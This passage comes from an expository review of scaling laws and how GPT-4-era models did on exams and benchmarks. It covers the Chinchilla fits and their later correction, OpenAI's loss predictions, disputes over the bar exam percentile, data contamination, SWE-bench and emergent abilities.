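| Data | 0.095 | Over two orders of magnitude | Doubling lowers loss by 6% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | A tenfold increase lowers loss by 11% |

Each law assumes that the other factors are not in short supply. A larger model trained on the same limited data soon stops improving.

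The network's shape had little effect on loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers. The simulated robots, by contrast, learned to move better with deeper networks. One possible reason for the difference is that average loss on text depends only slightly on problems that take many steps in sequence. Architecture mattered more than in Baidu's tests. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use.

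Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss curves did not flatten at the upper end of the range they tested. Their formulas had no term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss would eventually fall to zero, which the researchers knew was impossible for real text. They also tested the models on books and Wikipedia, which were not in the training data. Loss on these texts was slightly higher but fell in parallel with loss on the web pages, so the models' improvement extended beyond the collection they were trained on.

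Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to spend a larger compute budget. For ten times the compute, their fits recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, even though data has the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss after fewer tokens. The team therefore advised developers to train very large models and stop long before the loss levelled off.

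The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), extended the compute curve by two more orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". Several developers then built even larger models but trained them on around 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

One of these larger models, DeepMind's Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that its loss deviated noticeably from the trend, a roughly straight line through the losses of related models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's loss still followed the trend on a collection of books but was far off it on a set of summaries. The paper gives two possible explanations: Gopher had too little training, or the power law stopped holding at that scale. The second would have been evidence against the loss claim.

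Later work at DeepMind supported the first explanation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
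2. They set nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum between.
3. They fitted a formula for loss to all the results.

All three led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times as much data.

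Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model's loss improves as the updates become smaller. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. Partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss they measured was worse than in a run planned to end at that point. This mostly affected small compute budgets, where it favoured smaller models trained for longer, and so exaggerated how fast model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found little effect on fully trained models, but they advised stopping well before a model was fully trained.

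Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, mostly with over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. The relation between compute and the best model size seemed to curve slightly at the largest compute budgets.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts.

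Model size and amount of data were not the only differences between Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens and a different mixture of the same training data. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data, more of the test text may have appeared in its training data. They put more weight on tests where this was less of a concern, and Chinchilla did better on most of those too. The experiment showed that Gopher was too large for its data, but with only two models at that scale, it could not show that 70 billion parameters was the best size.

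### The Chinchilla formula

The third method produced the best-known scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E estimates the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Loss is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

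Under the formula, Gopher's loss could deviate from a straight line even if scaling had not broken down. If developers enlarge a model but train it on the same number of tokens, the second term shrinks while the third stays constant, so the curve flattens.

The loss formula also gives the best way to divide compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. At the best division, adding 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as adding 1 per cent more tokens. The best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β), which is close to one half when α and β are similar.

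Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a graph in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's colour. They left out five outliers with very little data for their size and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs.

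| Constant | Published | Before rounding | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Hoffmann and colleagues made two mistakes. They rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent for 100 billion tokens. More seriously, they averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers caused the fitting program to stop too early. They confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

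The early stop also explained why the paper gave a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. They estimate the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The published formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The error therefore didn't affect Chinchilla, but anyone who relied on the published formula alone would have trained models that were too small.

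With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, of which 0.050 comes from limited size and 0.132 from limited data. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, with 0.082 from size and 0.075 from data. Chinchilla's smaller size is thus predicted to raise its loss by 0.032 relative to Gopher's, while its extra text lowers it by 0.057. Training Gopher on 1 per cent more data would have reduced its loss almost three times as much as adding 1 per cent more parameters, while for Chinchilla the two would have helped about equally.

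The correction matters most for estimates of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.23 above the irreducible level with the original unrounded constants, but 0.16 above it with the corrected ones, which is about 30 per cent less. Both versions fit the measured models fairly well, but the difference matters more in predictions for far larger models.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

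Most of this evidence comes from curves that researchers fitted after training the models. A prediction made before training is a harder test, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such predictions.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law, plus a constant for irreducible loss, to these models' losses on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reports that it was highly accurate.

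The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model must write short Python functions. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the fraction of a model's attempts that work, by extrapolating from models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The graph in the report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group. The method required every model in the fit to have solved each problem at least once, given enough attempts, because very low pass rates are too hard to estimate. It could therefore predict that a model would become more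 reliable on problems that smaller models already solved occasionally, but not when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones always failed, which is closer to the kind of prediction needed to support the ability claim.

Outsiders could not check either prediction, because OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results and withheld GPT-4's data, training method and scale. Its graphs give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Companies are also more likely to publish successful forecasts than failed ones. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it is strong evidence for the loss claim, because the trend held over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But this evidence comes only from OpenAI's training method, which the company had designed to behave predictably at different scales.

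### How reliable the fits are

Later reviews have been more cautious about the details than about the overall trend. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling, of which 45 used power laws. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Li and colleagues warn that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the result, and they discuss papers with different conclusions about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which better data lowered the best ratio.

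A formula can fit existing models closely and still forecast poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside it. When fitted to only an L-shaped selection of those runs, its error at that distance was four times as large as with the full collection. The newer formula did much better than the Chinchilla formula on that selection but only slightly better on the full collection. The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend on which runs researchers have as well as on the formula.

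Chinchilla's practical advice, to grow parameters and data at similar rates, has held up better than its fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other teams that reached the same recommendation, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the advice robust.

There is no accepted explanation for why the loss used for language models follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls this an open question. The quantization theory is one candidate, but the evidence for it is limited. Without an accepted theory, researchers have little basis for saying where a trend should end, so their confidence that the next increase in scale will follow it rests mainly on how many earlier increases have.

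The laws also describe a particular way of training. DeepMind's runs never used the same text twice, so its formula does not cover developers who run short of fresh text and have to repeat it. A new architecture, cleaner data or a better optimizer can make a later model do better than an old scaling law predicts, and that extra gain would not be an effect of scale. It is also difficult to separate the effect of scale from such improvements in OpenAI's 2026 series of log-perplexity measurements, which bears on whether loss has since reached a plateau.

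### Lower loss and better abilities

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher also shows that loss is only loosely related to particular abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, which supports the view that lower loss usually brings broader ability. But it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, and on another collection of tests it did worse on mathematical induction and logical arguments. These are single comparisons and some of the differences may be due to chance, but they are some evidence against the view that lower loss improves reasoning in step with other abilities.

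On several tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones despite having lower loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed this trend on Hindsight Neglect, and listed the task as an example of how some abilities "remain hard to predict". People extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, and the smooth loss curve showed no sign of the reversal.

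## Exam and benchmark results

Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so evidence for the claim about abilities has to come from testing them directly. The best-known test results of this period are in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, which gives scores on exams written for people and on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. On most of them GPT-4 far outscored GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Supporters of scaling saw this as strong evidence that larger models become more capable at tasks of all kinds. Critics disputed some of the scores and suspected that many of the tests mainly measured memory.

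### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI reports GPT-4's scores on 34 exams. Fifteen are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. The rest include programming contests, theory papers for sommeliers, and the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. OpenAI used recent official papers or practice exams that it bought from publishers, and it did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams.

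For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI put a few sample questions in the prompt, with correct answers and explanations, and had the model write its own explanation for each answer. It collected most exams in pairs, tried out its prompts on one, and then ran the other once, which kept it from picking the best of many attempts. The model got a single attempt at each free-response question. Contractors experienced in marking essays graded the answers that depended on good writing, and OpenAI graded the others by the official guidelines.

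OpenAI then converted the results to each exam's own scale. For the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, it multiplied the fraction of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so GPT-4's 82.5 per cent on the quantitative part became 163. Finally, it estimated each score's percentile, the share of human test-takers who scored lower. AP exams have only five grades, so their percentiles are wide ranges.

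OpenAI used a different method for Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates competitors much as chess federations do. It ran the models on ten recent contests, with ten attempts at each problem, and calculated the rating at which each model would settle if it kept performing the same way. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing and received a rating of 0, which lowered its average. GPT-4 averaged 392 but reached about 1,300 in its best contest.

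| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (about 10th) | 298 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| SAT mathematics, out of 800 | 590 (about 70th) | 700 (about 89th) |
| GRE quantitative, out of 170 | 147 (about 25th) | 163 (about 80th) |
| GRE writing, out of 6 | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
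| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, out of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for pupils in the tenth school year or below. The exam has 25 questions with five options each and awards six points for a correct answer, so GPT-4 got five right, as many as one would expect from guessing. On the AMC 12, a harder competition for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60 points and GPT-3.5 scored 30. Luck has a large effect with so few questions, and GPT-4's scores changed to 36 on the AMC 10 and 48 on the AMC 12 when OpenAI ran the exams without their images.

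GPT-4 also did not improve on GPT-3.5 in writing, earning the same grades on the GRE essays and both AP English exams. On LeetCode, a website of programming practice problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

### MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval

OpenAI also reported results on seven benchmarks. Three of them come up constantly in arguments about scaling.

| Benchmark | Contents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
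|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 test questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words, which take two to eight steps of arithmetic | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 short programming tasks; automatic tests check the Python function that the model writes | 48.1% | 67.0% |

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark. It reported that GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent and estimated that specialists answering in their own subjects would score about 90 per cent. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored close to that estimate.

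The improvement on GSM8K is harder to interpret. OpenAI included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, along with problems from MATH, a harder collection. It held back the test questions, but GPT-4 was still trained on similar problems, and OpenAI advises treating the score as something between a measure of general ability and the result of training for the benchmark. OpenAI's table also lists a prompt asking for written reasoning for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 answered without it, part of the 35-point gap comes from the prompt.

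### What supporters concluded

The argument for scaling from these scores depends mainly on their breadth. Earlier systems that topped a benchmark often had special training or hand-built parts for it. GPT-4 beat the best of those systems on six of the seven benchmarks, and the same model passed exams in law and biology. If one training method produces gains in so many subjects, a general improvement is a simpler explanation than a separate trick for each. The Believer in *Will scaling work?* makes this argument, pointing to steady gains on MMLU, HumanEval and BIG-bench as models grow.

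OpenAI machine-translated MMLU into other languages, and in most of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 did in English. There is far less text in Welsh than in English about most of MMLU's 57 subjects, so GPT-4 was probably applying knowledge it had learned in other languages.

OpenAI also tested how post-training affected exam scores. It gave the multiple-choice parts of the exams to the base model and to the final model, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the final model 74.0, though their scores on single exams differed by up to 13 points in either direction. The averages suggest that GPT-4's exam ability came from pretraining, as Gwern's pretraining thesis would predict. OpenAI did not compare the models on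 free-response questions, where a base model is at a disadvantage because it has not learned to follow instructions.

Researchers outside OpenAI found similar jumps on exams that OpenAI had not reported. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested both models on the 2021 exam for plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 78 per cent. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports a rise from 58 to 85 per cent on three German medical licensing exams. Students averaged 76 per cent on those exams and needed about 60 per cent to pass.

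The surgery exam also shows that percentiles can make a gain in ability look larger than it is. GPT-4's 27 extra points raised the result from the 3rd percentile of the 1,255 trainees to the 97th. Human scores on a professional exam lie close together because the test-takers have had much the same education, so a moderate gain in correct answers can move a model past nearly all of them.

### The dispute over the bar exam

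GPT-4's most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which gives half its marks for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68 per cent for the average human. It did best on contracts, with 88 per cent, and was weaker than people on constitutional law and torts (the law of civil wrongs). On torts, it ranked the correct answer last of four about 15 per cent of the time. Its essays averaged 4.2 out of 6.

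Some of the same team had tested GPT-3.5 a few months earlier. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that it scored well above chance on the multiple-choice questions but did not pass. The researchers predicted that a model could pass that part within 18 months. GPT-4 passed it within about three months, and passed the essays too. Critics say the ability claim lacks predictions like this one, with a named test and a deadline, although this one did not specify a scale.

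GPT-4 scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, well above the pass mark of 270 in most of the states that use it. OpenAI's claim that this put GPT-4 in the top tenth of test-takers is disputed. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower. In Illinois, the median was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

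Martínez calculated GPT-4's percentile against several other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and worked out its spread from the pass rate and pass mark in New York. On that curve, 62 per cent of first-timers score below 298 and 31 per cent score below 270. GPT-4 therefore did better than 31 of every 69 people who passed, or 45 per cent. (His abstract gives 48, which in his conversion table belongs to a score of 300.)

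Martínez also checked the scores by running the multiple-choice questions 50 times, and got an average of 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original result. The wording of the prompt mattered more than he first thought. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when the prompt included worked examples and instructions about the exam. Among first-time test-takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

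He had more doubts about the essays. Official graders train for the task, follow a detailed rubric and first mark a shared set of essays to make their standards consistent. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published without their exact scores, and they knew they were grading GPT-4. Independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave scores at least as high, but they too seem to have worked without the official rubric or training. If the true essay score was nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th.

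These corrections don't put the pass in doubt, since GPT-4 scored 28 points above the pass mark. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 matters more for the scaling debate, and that improvement remains after Martínez's corrections. His method also lowers GPT-3.5, to the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, so the gain is 60 percentile points instead of 80. Martínez himself calls the improvement impressive. But his work does undermine the claim that GPT-4 wrote like a good lawyer. Its essays were weaker than 85 per cent of those by people who passed, and its high overall score came mainly from the multiple-choice half.

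### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Contamination is the most serious objection to all these scores, because GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the public internet, where exam questions and their answers are common. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without having the ability the question is supposed to test.

OpenAI ran its own contamination check. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the pretraining text, then took three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training text, it counted the question as contaminated. It recalculated each score without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

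The share of contaminated questions, meaning those GPT-4 had seen in training, ranged from zero for the bar exam and Codeforces to 39 per cent for the LSAT and 100 per cent for the GRE essays. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64 per cent of the contaminated questions correctly, against 84 per cent of the rest. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on the contaminated questions, with 76 per cent against 60. GPT-4 did better on contaminated questions about as often as it did worse, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall. A quarter of the HumanEval problems were contaminated, but removing them lowered the score only from 67.0 to 65.6. OpenAI left out BIG-bench because parts of it had been included in the training data by accident.

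This is useful evidence, but the check can miss paraphrased or translated questions, and OpenAI did not apply it to the post-training data. Nobody outside the company can repeat the check. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) makes this complaint about the bar exam result, for which Katz and colleagues relied on OpenAI to search the training data.

The check seems to have missed a good deal. OpenAI estimated that about 0.6 per cent of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, removed a wrong option from MMLU questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57 per cent of the time. Some options are easy to guess from the others, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of these matches.

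Programming problems gave the clearest sign of memorization. Shortly after GPT-4's release, the software engineer Horace He reported that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then found, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), that it could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021. Given only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared.

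These tests were small and informal, but a break so close to the cutoff is hard to explain without memorization. The break is also consistent with OpenAI's own results. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on recent Codeforces contests, where OpenAI found no contamination.

GPT-4 did better on other tests written after its training cutoff. The essay questions in the bar exam were from July 2022. GPT-4's best result on the three German medical exams was 91 per cent correct, on the one from April 2022. Medical exams test the same facts every year, so a model that knows enough medicine can do well on new questions. Programming contests are supposed to require a new idea each time, so having learned old solutions helps a model much less. Memorizing exact questions therefore explains some of GPT-4's successes, but not most of its gains in subjects that test knowledge.

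The most careful study of contamination covers GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI paid people to write more than 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that several families of models did worse on the new problems, as a model that had memorized the old ones would. The drop was as large as 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about as well on the new problems as on the old, and even the models with the largest drops could still solve many unseen problems. So GPT-4-class models had learned to do school arithmetic, although the study did not test harder mathematics.

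### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research, who had access to GPT-4 months before its release, tried to avoid contamination by inventing unusual tasks. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for diagrams. They argued that success on such varied tasks showed flexible understanding, and that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

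They also reported that GPT-4 got only 58 per cent of sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it had to answer immediately. When it wrote down the intermediate steps, it got all of them right for numbers up to 40. They concluded that it was bad at planning ahead because it could not go back and change what it had already written.

Most of the paper consists of single conversations that the researchers selected, an approach they admitted was subjective and informal. Readers cannot tell how many attempts failed or how much different wording would have changed the answers. Other scientists could not repeat the experiments because the team used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI changed before releasing it to the public. The researchers did not know what was in the training data, so they could not be certain that their tasks were new to the model. They also worked for Microsoft, which was OpenAI's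 largest investor.

These are good reasons not to treat the paper as a measurement of general intelligence, but some of its tests were more systematic. On 100 LeetCode problems published after the training cutoff, GPT-4 solved 38 per cent at the first attempt, twice as many as a version of GPT-3.5. This suggests that contamination had inflated GPT-4's programming scores but did not account for its improvement over GPT-3.5.

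### Exams and professional work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even accurate scores on new questions would reveal little about whether a model can do a professional's job, because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend studying how professionals use the models.

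An exam that is a good test of people's ability can be a poor test of a model's. A person who remembers enough law to pass can usually also follow a conversation, notice that a document is missing and keep track of a case for a month. Examiners do not need to test these abilities, because nearly every candidate has them. A language model may have the legal knowledge without these abilities. Martínez adds that the bar exam is closed-book for people, while GPT-4 in effect takes it open-book, because so much of its training text is stored in its parameters.

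*Caveat Lector* (2024) likewise argues that one pass on the bar exam is limited evidence about real legal problems, though it calls the result unquestionably impressive because GPT-4 had to draft memos about complicated situations. A comparison in OpenAI's own report suggests that exams and everyday use can be quite different. Across 5,214 real user requests, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70 per cent of the time, a clear improvement but much less dramatic than the jump on the bar exam.

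The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* similarly argues that benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval cannot be good measures of intelligence. One of the MMLU questions he picked at random asked who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. He says a model trained on the internet should know such facts, and that knowing them is no sign of intelligence. He adds that models already matched or beat the average person on both tests in 2023, when even the keenest supporters of scaling agreed that the models were much less intelligent than people.

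This is a strong argument against inferring general intelligence from a high score, but a weaker one against the claim that scaling was producing progress. Rising scores are evidence of greater ability if ability helps raise scores, and GSM1k indicates that it did, at least for arithmetic. But nobody can tell from an MMLU score how close a model is to AGI.

The Skeptic preferred tests of difficult abstractions, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles, or of long, independent work, such as SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real problems in large software projects. GPT-4 solved 1.7 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent, so he thought scaling had yet to produce much of the kind of ability that matters.

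### Why the comparison is not a clean test of scale

A clean test of scale would compare two models that differ only in size and in the data and compute scaled to match. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the models also differed in training data, methods and post-training. Known differences include the mathematics problems in GPT-4's pretraining mixture and its ability to process images, though image processing had little effect on most exams.

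Comparing the base model with the final model removes one of these complications for multiple-choice exams, but not for every test. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF.

Earlier models' bar exam results show how much scores can change for reasons other than size. Katz and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI's models on the multiple-choice half, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The three smallest versions of GPT-3 scored between 8.5 and 23.9 per cent, and the largest, text-davinci-001, scored 34.2. The later text-davinci-003 scored 45.1, and an early ChatGPT scored 49.2. OpenAI changed the training between these last three models and has not said how their sizes compare. According to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, this lack of information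 makes GPT-3.5's results hard to explain.

The exam results are therefore compatible with both scaling hypotheses. GPT-4 may have done better mainly because it was larger, or because OpenAI had also found better data and methods, and the scores don't favour either explanation. But they are evidence against the view that progress would stop at GPT-3.5.

### Where the tests stand in 2026

Most of these tests can no longer distinguish between leading models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has reached 93 per cent on MMLU, and that o4-mini, another of its reasoning models, has reached 99 per cent on HumanEval. MMLU scores cannot go much higher, because some of the test's official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Before GPT-5 appeared in 2025, models were already scoring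 close to 100 per cent on most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had managed a meaningful score, which makes it difficult to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on any one of them.

Later models also improved greatly on GPT-4's weakest results. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reports Codeforces ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and 2,724 for o3, which is higher than 99.8 per cent of human competitors. These ratings are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 392 from 2023, because the method was different. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is still very large, and most of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This fits the broader version of the strong hypothesis but not a version limited to pretraining.

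*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a user's description of a fault, and has to change the code so that the project's automatic tests pass. The best model solved under 2 per cent of the tasks when it relied on a search tool to find the relevant files. The higher figures the Skeptic quotes are for models that were told which files to change.

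In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. By the end of 2025 the best models were solving about 80 per cent of them. The Skeptic had chosen SWE-bench because models were so bad at it, but their scores rose as they had on the tests he dismissed. These systems were also trained in new ways and used software that let them run and test their code, so again the rise can't be attributed to scale alone.

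In February 2026, OpenAI announced, based on an audit, that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

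At least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the best results at the end of 2025. Anyone who saw scores level off there could easily have taken this for a limit of the models when the test was the cause. Contamination raises scores instead, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass even a test that rejects other correct solutions.

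## Tests across model sizes

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of scale. A better test uses a family of models that one developer has trained in much the same way at many sizes. Researchers give every model in the family the same task and see whether scores rise with scale, how suddenly they rise, and whether the smaller models' scores predict the largest model's score. This is the most direct way to test the ability claim, that lower loss keeps bringing new abilities.

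### Abilities that appear suddenly

On some tasks, scores stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to some size and clearly better beyond it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the jump.

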